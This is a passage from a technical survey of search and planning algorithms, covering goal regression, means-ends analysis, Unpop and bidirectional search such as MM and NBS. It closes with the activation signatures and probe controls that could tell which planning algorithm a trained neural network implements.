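| 5 | red onto green | red to table | |
| 6 | | green onto blue | |
| 7 | | red onto green | |

These two long plans come from a planner that rechecks the whole goal whenever it finishes a part of it. A planner that never undid a finished part would get stuck in both orders.

The shortest plan alternates between the two parts of the goal. Its first and third moves help put red on green, and its second puts green on blue. A planner with a goal stack cannot produce this plan by solving one part and then the other, because it would have to switch parts before finishing the first.

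This happens because means-ends analysis checks what an action adds and ignores what it deletes or blocks. Goal regression avoids the problem by tracking both parts of the goal together. If the last move were green onto blue, red would already have to be on green, but green can be moved only when its top is clear. No state satisfies both conditions, so the last move must be red onto green. Regressing twice more gives the move before that, green onto blue, and the one before it, blue to table.

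Sacerdoti describes several ways of repairing a planner that works on one part of the goal at a time. In the method of Waldinger and Warren, the planner starts from its two-move plan for red on green and regresses the goal of green on blue back past the last move. This shows that green has to be on blue before red goes on top, so the planner inserts a move of green onto blue between the two moves. Sacerdoti's own approach planned each part separately without fixing the order of all the steps, then merged the two plans so that neither damaged the other. Sussman's program, HACKER, started with simplifying assumptions that were known to risk faulty plans, and corrected the faults afterwards.

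Another repair, still within means-ends analysis, is to keep all unfinished goals available. At each point, the planner either chooses an action for one of them or carries out an action that is now possible. The planner Prodigy searches this way, so it can choose actions for both parts of the blocks problem before carrying out either.

### Recomputing the subgoals after every action

McDermott (1999), in *Using Regression-Match Graphs to Control Search in Planning*, went further and removed the stored goals. GPS, STRIPS and Prodigy store the actions so far and a structure of unfinished goals. McDermott's planner, Unpop, stores only the actions. After each one, it computes the resulting state and rebuilds the subgoal structure from scratch.

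This structure is the regression-match graph. Unpop begins with the goal facts that are false in the present state. For each one, it finds every action that could add it and regresses that fact alone through the action, which gives the action's preconditions. It matches these against the present state and repeats the process for any that are false. The branches end at facts that are already true or that no action can achieve. The graph therefore contains every way of reaching the goal, while a stack contains only the one that was chosen.

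The graph also gives an estimate of the remaining work. Leaving out variables such as "some key", this is the fact-by-fact sum described under goal regression, measured from the present state and using the cheapest action for each missing fact. Unpop considers only actions that are possible now and that belong to some complete route through the graph. Applied to the robot, the rules give:

| Present state | Estimated effort | Steps really needed | Actions considered |
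|---|---|---|---|
| in-A, key-in-B | 4 | 5 | go A to B |
| in-B, key-in-B | 5 | 4 | take key, go B to A |
| in-B, have-key | 4 | 3 | go B to A |
| in-A, have-key | 2 | 2 | unlock |
| in-A, have-key, open | 1 | 1 | enter |

The first estimate is too low because the graph doesn't account for the robot leaving A when it goes to B. The second is too high because it counts the return to A twice, once for unlock and once for enter. Unpop still finds the right plan because it has only one real choice, in the second row. Going back to A there would repeat the start state, so Unpop discards that option.

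The same rules handle the Sussman anomaly. Both parts of the goal are in the graph from the beginning, with an estimated effort of 3. Unpop considers moving blue to the table, blue onto green, or green onto blue. It rebuilds the graph for each move and gets estimated efforts of 2, 4 and 3, so it chooses to move blue to the table and continues from there. It does not need to decide which part of the goal to finish first.

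Unpop does means-ends analysis without remembering its subgoals from one action to the next. A network that worked the same way could compute everything it needs from the present state and the goal. Finding that a network stores no list of pending goals would therefore be evidence against a goal stack, but not against means-ends analysis.

In one of McDermott's test problems, Unpop has to replace a refrigerator's compressor, which means removing the screws that hold a panel and later putting them all back. After it removes one screw, the new graph contains a reason to remove the next, but also a reason to put the first one back, because the refrigerator can't be switched on without it. Unpop keeps no record that it is halfway through a job, so it explores many combinations of screws in and screws out. To address this, McDermott added a tie-breaking rule. When actions have equal estimates,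 Unpop chooses the one most closely connected in the graph to the action it has just taken.

On the Sussman anomaly, this tie-break favours the wrong move. After Unpop moves blue to the table, putting red onto green and putting green onto blue look equally good, and the rule selects red onto green because red was cleared for that move. With best-first search, which always extends the plan with the best score, Unpop goes back to green onto blue once the next graph shows the mistake. Its other mode, hill climbing, keeps only the best next steps and commits to one of them, so this kind of mistake can last much longer.

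McDermott reports that Unpop solved many standard problems with very little search. He attributes its main errors to ignoring what actions delete. Unpop's estimates were better at ranking the next actions from one state than at comparing plans from distant parts of the search.

Any planner that works on differences has more trouble with an action that prevents a future loss. In a problem by Edwin Pednault, a paycheck is in a briefcase at home, and the briefcase has to go to the office while the paycheck stays. The solution is to take the paycheck out first, but the paycheck is already at home, so this action removes no difference. Unpop can find the action only by first planning to move the briefcase and detecting that the paycheck would go with it. It then uses regression to work out what would have kept the paycheck at home, and plans to take it out before the move. McDermott's experiments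 never tested this repair because none of their problems required it.

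## Bidirectional search: working from both ends until the two searches meet

In bidirectional search, the forward and backward searches each have a frontier, the states or subgoals they have reached but not yet expanded. At each step, the algorithm chooses a side, expands one item on that side's frontier by generating everything one step beyond it, and checks whether any new item matches one on the other frontier. If one does, the forward path to the meeting point and the backward path from it form a complete plan.

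Searching from both ends saves work because search trees grow exponentially with depth. Suppose each state has 4 continuations and the shortest solution takes 10 steps. A search from one end has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 nodes (items in the search tree) at its deepest level. Two searches of 5 steps have 4⁵ = 1,024 each, or 2,048 together. Counting every level, the totals are 1,398,101 and 2,730. In general, if each state has b continuations and the solution has length d, a blind search, which has no estimates to guide it, generates on the order of bᵈ nodes from one end and bᵈᐟ² from both (Barker and Korf, 2015, *Limitations of Front-to-End Bidirectional Heuristic Search*).

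### The meeting test

In the robot's problem, the forward search takes three steps (go to B, take the key, go back to A) to reach a state with in-A and have-key. In the backward search, applying the regression rule to enter and then to unlock turns the goal {in-C} into the subgoal {in-A, have-key}. The searches meet there, and the plan has 3 + 2 = 5 steps.

The planner has to check whether the state satisfies the subgoal, G′ ⊆ s, not whether the two are equal. The state has twelve facts, because it includes a setting for each of the ten lamps, and the subgoal has two. A forward search that tries shorter paths first generates between 68 and 243 other states before it reaches this state, compared with at least 630 if it has to reach room C. The backward side needs only four subgoals. Bidirectional search is therefore more efficient than forward search here, but a backward search alone would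 need only seven subgoals and no forward states.

Planners usually store visited states in hash tables, which find only exact copies and so miss this kind of match. Alcázar, Fernández and Borrajo (2014), in *Analyzing the Impact of Partial States on Duplicate Detection and Collision*, give this as the main reason such planners had not used bidirectional search. They stored the backward subgoals in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions about facts, so that they could check whether a state satisfied any of the subgoals.

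Alcázar and colleagues then tried it on 14 domains from the 2011 planning competition. A forward planner solved 219 problems and a backward planner 129. Sharing the time between the two, without comparing their frontiers, solved 228. Adding the meeting test lowered the total to 227, because on one problem the planner ran out of time working out which subgoal the state had satisfied. These planners were looking for any plan, not the shortest, and they explain that such searches commit to narrow parts of the space and often miss each other until one has almost finished. A system can run forward and backward searches side by side and gain nothing from checking whether they meet, so finding both searches in a box-pushing network, for example, would not show that the network compares them.

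### Why the first meeting may not give the shortest path

Consider a small road map with six places. S is the start, T is the goal, and every road runs both ways.

| Road | Cost |
|---|---|
| S to A | 2 |
| A to B | 2 |
| B to T | 2 |
| S to X | 4 |
| X to T | 4 |
| S to D | 2 |

The shortest route is S, A, B, T, with a length of 6. The route through X has fewer roads but a length of 8, and D is a dead end. Expanding S reaches A, X and D. Expanding T reaches B and X. X is now on both frontiers, so the searches have met on the route of length 8, but neither has found the road from A to B yet.

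The algorithm therefore keeps searching until no undiscovered route could be cheaper than the best one it has, whose cost is U. Write g for the cost of the best path a search has found to a node. An undiscovered route must get to the forward frontier, which costs at least the smallest g there (gminF), and from the backward frontier to the goal, which costs at least the smallest g on that side (gminB). In between it has at least one more road, costing at least as much as the cheapest road on the map (ε). The search can stop when

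U ≤ gminF + gminB + ε

After the two searches first meet, the right-hand side is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and U is 8, so the search continues. If it expands A next, it finds the road to B, U falls to 6, and the search stops.

When every step counts equally and both searches finish each level before starting the next, the first meeting gives the shortest path, because the searches would have met at an earlier level if a shorter one existed. This holds for the robot if each action counts as one step. It is no longer guaranteed when the searches use estimates to choose what to expand next.

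### Estimates, and the belief that frontiers miss each other

A*, the standard one-ended search with estimates, always expands the node with the smallest f = g + h, where g is the cost so far and h estimates the remaining cost. If h never overestimates, A* returns a shortest path. The obvious way to make it bidirectional is to run A* from both ends, using one estimate of the distance to the goal and another of the distance from the start, called front-to-end estimates. Pohl tried this in 1971 and found it did worse than searching from one end.

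For decades the accepted explanation was that the two frontiers slid past each other without touching, and Pohl compared them to missiles. Researchers responded with front-to-front estimates, which aim each node at the opposite frontier instead of at the far end. For a node n, the algorithm estimates the distance to each node m on the other frontier, adds m's known cost to its own end, and takes the smallest total:

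h(n) = min over m of [h(n, m) + g(m)]

These estimates are more accurate because h(n, m) covers a shorter distance and g(m) is already known from the other search. But a frontier can hold millions of nodes, and every new node needs an estimate for each of them.

Kaindl and Kainz (1997), in *Bidirectional Heuristic Search Reconsidered*, showed that the missile explanation was wrong. They ran BS*, an improved version of Pohl's algorithm with front-to-end estimates, on the Fifteen Puzzle, in which fifteen numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four frame. On the 59 instances that fitted in memory, the searches first met after generating, on average, 7.2% of all the nodes they would eventually generate. Frontiers that missed each other could not have produced solutions so early. The first solution was on average only 6.3% longer than the best. The searches found the optimal solution after generating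 22.4% of the nodes, and the remaining work went into proving that nothing shorter existed.

They also found that in Pohl's original algorithm the frontiers meet and then continue through each other, so both searches explore the same region. In a sufficiently symmetric space, the algorithm expands nearly twice as many nodes as A*. Nilsson had predicted a factor of two, but he based it on the missile picture, which wrongly assumes that the frontiers pass without meeting.

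How much of the search goes to proving a solution optimal depends on how good the estimates are. With much stronger estimates, Barker and Korf found optimal solutions only after 90% of the node expansions on the Fifteen Puzzle and 96% on Rubik's Cube. Strong estimates leave few deep nodes to expand, so the frontiers have few places to meet. This does not support the missile explanation, but it means that a long proof phase is not a general feature of bidirectional search.

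Researchers still want the accuracy of front-to-front estimates with less computation. *Front-to-Attractors* (Zou, Saleem and Likhachev, 2026) compares each node with a small set of "attractors", earlier nodes chosen so that the best known path to every frontier node passes through one of them. This estimate is never higher than the front-to-front one, so the search still finds a shortest path.

The attractor version worked well on maze maps. It made 3.1 million estimates and expanded 138,000 nodes, while full front-to-front search made 34.9 million estimates and expanded 134,000 nodes. Front-to-end search expanded 280,000 nodes. The attractor version was also the fastest, taking 0.66 seconds against 1.04 and 1.10 for the other two.

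On the Fifteen Puzzle, however, the goal stayed in the set of attractors. An estimate to the goal is never higher than one that goes through another attractor, so the method ended up using front-to-end estimates. A modified version cut expansions from 307,000 to 20,000 but needed 233 million estimates, more than twice as many as full front-to-front search needed.

BAE*, which uses only front-to-end estimates, was faster than every attractor version in all four sets of problems. *On Parallel External-Memory Bidirectional Search* (2024) explains that BAE* corrects its estimates using errors it can already measure. The forward search takes the cost of its path from the start to a node, subtracts the backward search's estimate for that stretch, and adds the difference to f.

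### MM: a search that stays within its own half

Holte, Felner and colleagues (2016), in *Bidirectional Search That Is Guaranteed to Meet in the Middle*, introduced MM. Earlier algorithms with estimates could push one search far past the midpoint of the solution, which throws away the saving from halving the depth. MM changes only the order of expansion. Each node gets the priority

max(f, 2g)

and MM expands the node with the lowest priority on either frontier. Let C* be the cost of the shortest path. MM never expands a node whose g is more than C*/2, in either direction.

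To run it on the road map, MM needs an estimate for each place. All of these are at or below the true distance.

| | S | A | B | X | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost to T | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Estimated cost from S | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

MM can break ties in any way. Here a tie goes to the side with fewer expansions so far, and to the forward side if the counts are equal. The numbers after the place names are priorities.

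| Node expanded | Forward frontier | Backward frontier | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | S 5 | T 5 | none |
| S, forward | A 5, X 8, D 9 | T 5 | none |
| T, backward | A 5, X 8, D 9 | B 5, X 8 | 8 |
| A, forward | B 8, X 8, D 9 | B 5, X 8 | 6 |

A, for example, has g = 2 and h = 3, so f is 5 and 2g is 4, and its priority is 5. MM stops when

U ≤ max(C, fminF, fminB, gminF + gminB + ε)

where C is the lowest priority on either frontier, and fminF and fminB are the smallest f on each side. Each term is a lower bound on what any undiscovered path could cost. After T the maximum is 6 and U is 8. After A the maximum is still 6 and U has come down to 6, so MM stops with the shortest path after three expansions.

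D is only 2 from the start, so a blind search might have expanded it, but its estimate gives it an f of 9. The 2g term delays B in the forward search. B has g = 4, which is past the midpoint at 3. Its f is 6, but its 2g is 8, so it goes to the back of the queue and is left for the backward search.

The guarantee follows from a short argument, which Holte, Felner and colleagues (2017) give in full in *MM*. Until MM finds a shortest path, some such path has one node on the forward frontier and another on the backward frontier, with an unexplored gap between them. The two nodes' g values add up to at most C*, so at least one of them is at most C*/2. That node has 2g ≤ C*, and because the estimates never overestimate, it also has f ≤ C*. Its priority is therefore at most C*. Any node beyond the midpoint has a priority above C*, so MM does not expand one before it finds a shortest path.

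A later variant, WMM, accepts a path up to W times as long as the shortest to reduce searching. According to *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (2025), the best version uses the priority g + max(g, W·h), and neither side goes beyond W·C*/2. When W = 1, this is the same priority that MM uses.

### How few expansions could be enough?

Suppose the estimates are consistent, meaning that h never drops by more than the cost of the step taken. A* then has to expand every node whose f is below C*, and so does any other one-ended search that always returns a shortest path. A two-ended search has no such compulsory nodes, because it can always cover a node's part of the space from the other side. What it has are compulsory pairs, which come from *Sufficient Conditions for Node Expansion in Bidirectional Heuristic Search* (2017). For a node u reached from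 the start and a node v reached from the goal, the bound is

lb(u, v) = max(f(u), f(v), g(u) + g(v))

with each value taken from that node's own search. If lb(u, v) is below C*, the algorithm must expand u forward or v backward. Otherwise it could not rule out a cheap connection between them.

*Front-to-End Bidirectional Heuristic Search with Near-Optimal Node Expansions* (Chen, Holte and colleagues, 2017) uses the compulsory pairs to calculate a lower bound on the number of expansions. It draws a line between the two nodes of each pair. The bound is the size of the smallest set of nodes that touches every line, known as a minimum vertex cover. On the road map, the compulsory pairs join S or A on the forward side to T or B on the backward side. S and A together touch all four lines, so the bound is 2. MM used three expansions, but no search could use fewer, because the shortest path has three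 roads and each expansion reveals only one of them.

Computing the smallest set in advance would take longer than solving the problem. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, NBS, instead takes the pair with the lowest bound and expands both nodes. At least one of the two had to be expanded anyway, so NBS never expands more than twice the minimum number of nodes needed to cover the compulsory pairs. On the road map it expands four nodes, S and T and then A and B, which is exactly twice the minimum.

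No algorithm of this kind has a better worst case. Chen and colleagues give two small graphs that look identical before the first expansion. Expanding the goal is enough in one and expanding the start is enough in the other, so whichever the algorithm tries first, it does two expansions instead of one on one of the graphs. The bound doesn't count pairs whose lb equals C*, and an algorithm can still waste effort on those.

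### When searching from both ends does not pay

Barker and Korf argue that two-ended search with front-to-end estimates will almost always do worse than at least one of A* and blind two-ended search. They call an estimate weak if a one-ended search using it expands most of its nodes beyond the midpoint of the solution. A weak estimate mainly removes deep nodes, which a blind two-ended search never reaches, so adding the estimate to that search saves little. With a strong estimate, A* expands most of its nodes before the midpoint. Adding a search from the other end then expands many more nodes near the goal and removes only the few that A* would have expanded past the midpoint.

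In tests on seven puzzles, the share of nodes before the midpoint was 93% for the Fifteen Puzzle and 90% for Rubik's Cube, but 31% for a four-peg version of the Towers of Hanoi. As expected from the argument, A* expanded 20% fewer nodes than BS* on the Fifteen Puzzle and 15% fewer on Rubik's Cube. On 100 Hanoi problems with 20 disks, blind two-ended search averaged 217 seconds, while one-ended search with estimates averaged 793.

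Barker and Korf argued, without claiming a proof, that bidirectional search with heuristic estimates is unlikely in practice to beat both unidirectional heuristic search and bidirectional brute-force search. They constructed a graph on which it does beat both, and their argument excludes front-to-front estimates.

Holte and colleagues replied that the argument assumes both searches stop at the midpoint, which no earlier algorithm that used estimates was guaranteed to do. On Rubik's Cube, BS* had often searched 13 moves deep from each end when the solution had at most 16 moves. They tested MM on a puzzle in which the player sorts a stack of ten pancakes by flipping the top part of the stack. The standard estimate counts the pairs of neighbouring pancakes that don't belong next to each other, and they weakened it by ignoring the smallest pancakes. The table gives the average number of expansions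 on problems with ten-flip solutions.

| Pancakes ignored | A* | MM | Blind two-ended search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 91 | 6,070 |
| 1 | 909 | 771 | 6,070 |
| 2 | 12,124 | 5,037 | 6,070 |
| 3 | 68,344 | 8,415 | 6,070 |
| 4 | 270,337 | 8,944 | 6,070 |

A* does best with the most accurate estimate and blind two-ended search does best with the least accurate ones, as Barker and Korf would expect. Over a range of estimates in between, MM beats both, which their argument leaves out. Much of MM's advantage there comes from its midpoint rule, the 2g term. When the estimate ignored two pancakes, MM without that term expanded 21,641 nodes, more than A*.

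The last column also shows that MM, with three or four pancakes ignored, does worse than the same search with no estimate. Barley, Riddle and colleagues (2018), in *GBFHS*, describe this as a general problem with MM, which can expand more nodes when given a more accurate estimate. Their algorithm assumes a solution length, divides it between the two sides, searches within those limits, and raises the length by one if it finds nothing. When every step has the same weight, it can stop as soon as the two searches meet. With four pancakes ignored, it expanded about a third as many nodes as MM.

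Two-ended search with estimates can be worthwhile, contrary to earlier claims, but only in a limited range of cases, and A* is still better when the estimates are very accurate. On the hardest Rubik's Cube position, 20 moves from solved, a disk-based version of MM with no estimates expanded 38.5 billion nodes. A one-ended search expanded 3.03 trillion nodes with a fairly weak estimate and 24.6 billion with a 114-gigabyte table of estimates.

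Having many goal states causes a different problem, because MM and NBS start the backward search from a single state and the robot's goal is true in 1,024 states. Regression covers all of these states with one subgoal, but testing whether the two searches have met is then harder, and the estimates are weaker.

Backward search can handle actions that are hard to reverse. The robot cannot leave room C, but the search can still trace the enter action backward. Kaindl and Kainz point out that the algorithm only has to find the states from which an action leads to the present one, just as a driver can work out which one-way streets lead to an address. This is harder when there are many such states.

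Suppose each state has 4 continuations forward and 16 backward, and the solution again takes 10 steps. Meeting at the midpoint gives 4⁵ + 16⁵ = 1,049,600 nodes at the deepest levels, slightly more than searching forward all the way. Seven steps forward and three back give 4⁷ + 16³ = 20,480. The midpoint is the right place to meet only if the two directions take about the same amount of computation. Many algorithms handle this with Pohl's rule of always expanding the side with the smaller frontier, and Barley and colleagues' algorithm lets the user choose the split.

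If searching in one direction always takes much less work, Barker and Korf recommend searching only that way. If the easier direction changes unpredictably from problem to problem, searching from both ends can help even with strong estimates, because the easier side will solve most of the problems by itself.

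## What each algorithm predicts about activations, and which predictions can be tested

Goal regression, means-ends analysis and bidirectional search all give the robot the same five steps, but each computes different intermediate results. A network running one of these algorithms would have to hold that algorithm's intermediate results in its activations. A signature is an observable feature expected under one algorithm but not under a named rival. The rival can be another of the three algorithms, an unguided forward search, or stored rules like the five that steer the robot to room C without planning.

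Evidence for a signature can come from decoding (a probe extracts the predicted quantity from the activations), order of appearance (quantities become decodable in the predicted sequence of layers or ticks), or causal effect (changing the quantity changes the output as predicted).

### The five-step plan, one layer at a time

Suppose a network receives the start state and the goal, and advances its search by exactly one step per layer. The table shows what each layer would add before the robot moves. It omits the lamps and the subgoals that don't lead to a solution.

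| Layer | Goal regression | Means-ends analysis | Forward search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {in-A, open} | open | {in-B, key-in-B} |
| 2 | {in-A, have-key} | have-key | {in-B, have-key} |
| 3 | {in-B, have-key} | in-B | {in-A, have-key} |
| 4 | {in-B, key-in-B} | none missing, so go A to B | {in-A, have-key, open} |
| 5 | {in-A, key-in-B} | | {in-C, have-key, open} |

Searching from one end takes five layers. Regression finds the last action of the plan first, and forward search finds the first action first. A bidirectional network would add the regression entry and the forward entry at each layer. It would finish at layer 3, when the forward state {in-A, have-key} satisfies the subgoal from layer 2. The first and last actions would appear at layer 1, the second and fourth at layer 2, and the third at layer 3.

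Means-ends analysis finds its first action after four layers. It plans the return to A only after the robot has left, so its column doesn't include the return.

Only the table's entries for open, have-key and in-B are informative. In-A and key-in-B are true at the start and in-C is in the goal, so a probe could read all three from the input of any network. Open, have-key and in-B are false at the start, so a network has to compute that they are needed. Forward search also represents have-key in the states it simulates, so telling the algorithms apart requires problems in which the robot could get the key but has no use for it, such as one with the goal {in-B}.

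### Why a layer need not be a step

Nobody knows in advance how much of a search one layer carries out. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers to find the next step on a path through a random graph, then traced how information moved between tokens. For each point in the graph, the network built a set of the points reachable from it, or of the points that could reach it. Each layer merged pairs of these sets, so a set could double in size at every layer. Three doublings turn one state into eight, enough to cover the six states in the robot's plan. A one-ended search that worked this way could therefore finish in three layers, the same number as a bidirectional search that takes one step per layer from each end, so counting layers cannot distinguish the two.

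The networks also did not always merge the largest sets available. They had more layers than their graphs required, so training did not require it.

A planning step can take more than one layer, and steps can happen out of order. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a six-layer network that finds paths through trees. Its first layer only brings the two ends of each edge together in one place, which leaves at most five layers for climbing towards the root. The network also starts climbing from several other points at once and joins the pieces later. A network that did this with the robot's problem might work backward from have-key at layer 1 and reach {in-B, key-in-B} three layers earlier than in the table.

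In a recurrent network, the search can continue over many ticks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a box-pushing network with three layers and three ticks per move. The decoded plans kept improving when the network had 15 extra ticks.

Even the direction of search may not be fixed. In one of the graph-searching networks, points on the path copied information from one step nearer the start in layers 1 and 2, two steps nearer in layer 3 and four in layer 4, which *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* interprets as searching backward. In another, layers 1 and 4 searched backward and layers 2 and 3 searched forward. The paper suggests that the direction may depend on the network's random initial weights. But the two networks also had different training data, so comparing them does not show which of the two mattered.

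The order in which a network writes its answer doesn't show which direction it searched in. In the tree task of *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), the network has to find the path from goal to root first, then reverse it to write the path from root to goal.

It is therefore safer to predict the order in which steps become decodable than the specific layers where they do. Under regression, a step nearer the goal should become decodable no later than the step before it in the plan. This still assumes that the network works from one end. If it merges paths from every state at once, all the single steps may become decodable together.

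### The table of signatures

The last column shows whether a signature comes from experiments on a network or only from the algorithm's definition.

| Signature | Predicted by | Rival it excludes | Evidence needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testable now** | | | | |
| Unmet preconditions are decodable before any action | regression, means-ends | stored move rules | decoding, causal effect | definition |
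| Steps near the goal appear first | regression | forward search, recalled plan | order of appearance | Brinkmann and colleagues |
| Early computation depends on the goal and not the start | regression | means-ends, forward search | causal effect | definition; related test by Brinkmann and colleagues |
| Irrelevant facts (the lamps) are absent from the plan representation | regression, means-ends | unguided forward search | decoding, causal effect | definition |
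| **Testable under stated conditions** | | | | |
| Two partial plans meet | bidirectional search | one-ended search | order of appearance, causal effect | growth from both ends: Bush and colleagues; meeting test: definition |
| A code for the difference between state and goal | means-ends | regression | causal effect | definition |
| Effort grows with backward branching | regression | forward search | errors or ticks used | definition |
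| **Largely out of reach** | | | | |
| An ordered frontier | A*, MM | parallel search | decoding of priorities, causal effect | definition |
| A list of visited nodes | search that drops repeats | search that repeats work | decoding, causal effect | definition |
| A last-in-first-out goal stack | means-ends with stored goals | means-ends that rebuilds its subgoals | order of use, causal effect | definition |
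| A guarantee of the shortest plan | A*, MM | good rules of thumb | proof about the weights | definition |

### Signatures that researchers can test now

Before the first move, have-key is a subgoal in both regression and means-ends analysis, but not in the five stored rules. Decoding have-key from the activations is not enough to distinguish these two algorithms from the stored rules, because whether the robot needs the key follows from the input. The researcher also has to erase the subgoal from the activations. If the network was planning from it, the robot should stop going to B for the key but still go there when B is the goal.

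The order in which plan steps appear in a network's activations can wrongly suggest backward planning. In the robot's world, every plan that leads to room C ends with the enter action, so a probe can predict that action from the goal alone. Steps near the goal would then seem to appear first in any network, even one that doesn't work backward from the goal. To avoid this, the researcher has to use a goal that several different last actions can achieve, and compare each step's probe with one trained on the raw input.

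A researcher can test whether early computation depends on the start by swapping activations between problems with the same goal and different starts. Suppose the robot has the key in one problem and has to fetch it in the other. Regression has the subgoal {in-A, have-key} at layer 2 in both problems, so moving that layer's subgoal from the first problem into the second should change nothing. Means-ends analysis has no subgoal at layer 2 in the first problem, because the robot can already unlock the door. The swap would therefore remove have-key from the second problem, and the robot would try to unlock the door without the key. The swap must leave out any part of the activations that only copies the start state.

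Brinkmann and colleagues used one such method, causal scrubbing. They replaced a layer's output with its output on a different tree that shared only the point the layer should have reached, and checked whether the network still performed well.

The lamps require more care, because a failed probe is weak evidence of absence. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed probe shows only that a linear probe cannot extract the property at the chosen place. The lamps are also part of the input, so their settings will probably be somewhere in the activations however the network plans. The prediction is therefore about the representation of the plan. If two problems differ only in their lamps, swapping that representation between them should have no effect. The researcher should also include problems whose goal mentions a lamp and check that the same probe then finds it in the plan. This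 check is needed to rule out that the network learned in training to discard all lamps, which would not be evidence about how it searches.

A network that represents irrelevant objects may still be planning backward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model walking through a grid picked up a useless key in 17% of attempts, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

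### Signatures that depend on the experiment

If two partial plans meet, that suggests bidirectional search only if one of them was built forward from the current state. Brinkmann and colleagues' network also joins partial paths, but it builds all of them backward. A researcher therefore has to establish the direction in which each part was built, then show that the network compares the parts. One way to show this is to change one part so that it no longer fits the other, and check whether the network adjusts them to fit again. Without evidence of comparison, the network might just be running two separate searches at the same time.

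A probe for the difference between state and goal will almost always succeed if the activations contain both, because the difference is easy to compute from them. A more informative test uses problems with the same difference but different states and goals. For example, one problem could have the goal {in-C, lamp-1-on} with lamp 1 already on, and another the goal {in-C, lamp-2-on} with lamp 2 already on. In means-ends analysis, only in-C is missing in both problems, so the activations that encode the difference should be interchangeable. Regression keeps the lamp facts in its subgoals, so swapping the activations that encode a subgoal would put the wrong lamp in it.

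Effort is hard to measure in a transformer, which does the same amount of arithmetic on every input of a given length. Extra branches might cause more errors and, in a recurrent network, a need for more ticks. The experiment also has to change backward branching without changing forward branching. Adding entrances to C from sealed rooms would do this, since a backward search has to consider them but the robot can never use them. Adding more keys to room B would increase forward branching too, because the robot could pick up any of them. Even with the right change, a network that extends many branches in parallel might show no extra effort until it runs out of capacity to represent them.

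### Signatures that are largely out of reach

An ordered frontier makes sense for a program that expands one node at a time, but the graph-searching and path-finding networks extend many paths at once, so they may not have a queue. Even if they have one, a probe for its priorities could easily be detecting something correlated with them, such as distance from the goal. A researcher would need problems in which the priorities and the correlated quantity rank the same nodes differently, and would then have to show that the network extends nodes in order of priority.

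When a language model writes out its search, the visited nodes are already in the text, so a probe that finds them in the activations may be detecting only a record of the input. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) tested transformers that write out a depth-first walk through a tree, which requires recognising that all the children of a node have been visited before returning to its parent. Accuracy fell exponentially with the number of children. One would expect this if the network had to find each child separately in the text, and it is not evidence that the activations hold a finished list of visited nodes.

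A goal stack for the robot would hold in-C, open, have-key and in-B. Each of these facts depends on the next, so any network that represents those dependencies would hold the same facts in the same order, with or without a stack. Goals with several independent parts would be more informative, but a planner can choose the same next action by rebuilding its subgoals each time, as McDermott's Unpop does. To test for a stack, the researcher would have to change the order of the stored goals without changing which goals are stored, then see whether the network works on the most recent one.

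No set of tests can establish that a network always finds the shortest plan, though one failure is enough to refute that claim. A network that performs well over a range of problems often fails outside that range. One graph-searching network, trained on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead, also solved problems requiring 13 and 14, but none that required more.

### Information that is present but unused

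A probe can predict many of a model's future outputs even when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a task that needs no planning. They count a representation of a later word as a plan only if it causes the model to write both that word and a context that leads up to it. For instance, a model that is about to call someone "an accountant" should write "an" because it already represents "accountant". In the robot's case, a representation of "enter" would have to cause the robot both to enter C eventually and to go to B for the key now.

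Probes can recover information that a network doesn't use, and can miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In middle layers, patching the activations for the parts of the image containing objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations for those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer. *Where's the Plan?* similarly found that in most of the language models it studied, the coming rhyme could be decoded at the end of a line, but the model didn't rely on it there.

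A single probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into features and compared those the probe relied on with those that mattered to the model. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed the output much more often than removing the same number that only the probe used.

The next step is to edit activations with a probe. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two problems from earlier work. An edit can leave the information recoverable elsewhere, or it can damage other properties correlated with it. If a researcher erases "the robot needs the key" and the robot no longer goes to B, the edit may have erased the key's location. Probes for the other facts should therefore give the same readings before and after the edit.

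Edits to activations need a baseline too. Bush and colleagues tried to steer their box-pushing network onto a longer route by adding directions taken from trained probes. Adding random directions of similar size produced the longer route in 28% to 34% of cases, depending on the layer, so a 30% success rate with the probe directions would not have shown that those directions had a specific effect.

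### Controls for a probe

The simplest control is to train the same probe on the raw input. Brinkmann and colleagues used a probe to try to decode the tree's edges before and after the first layer. It scored 0.11 before and 1.00 after, where 1 is perfect, so the first layer must have combined information about the two ends of each edge.

In the robot's world, this control would rule out the most obvious experiment, which is to probe for whether the robot needs the key. If the goal is either room B or room C and the robot is not yet in C, it needs the key exactly when the goal is C, the door is locked and it doesn't already have the key. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, so it can compute this from the raw input with a weight of 1 on in-C in the goal, weights of −1 on open and have-key, and a threshold of ½. Perfect accuracy on the activations would therefore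 be no evidence of planning. The test needs worlds in which whether a key is needed depends on a chain of doors in a way that a weighted sum can't compute.

The second control is a network with the same architecture and random weights. Random layers still mix their inputs, which may make a property easier to decode than from the raw input. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* applied its whole method to an untrained network and did not find the path-merging algorithm there. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that standard scores for how well a feature can be explained do not separate trained networks from random ones.

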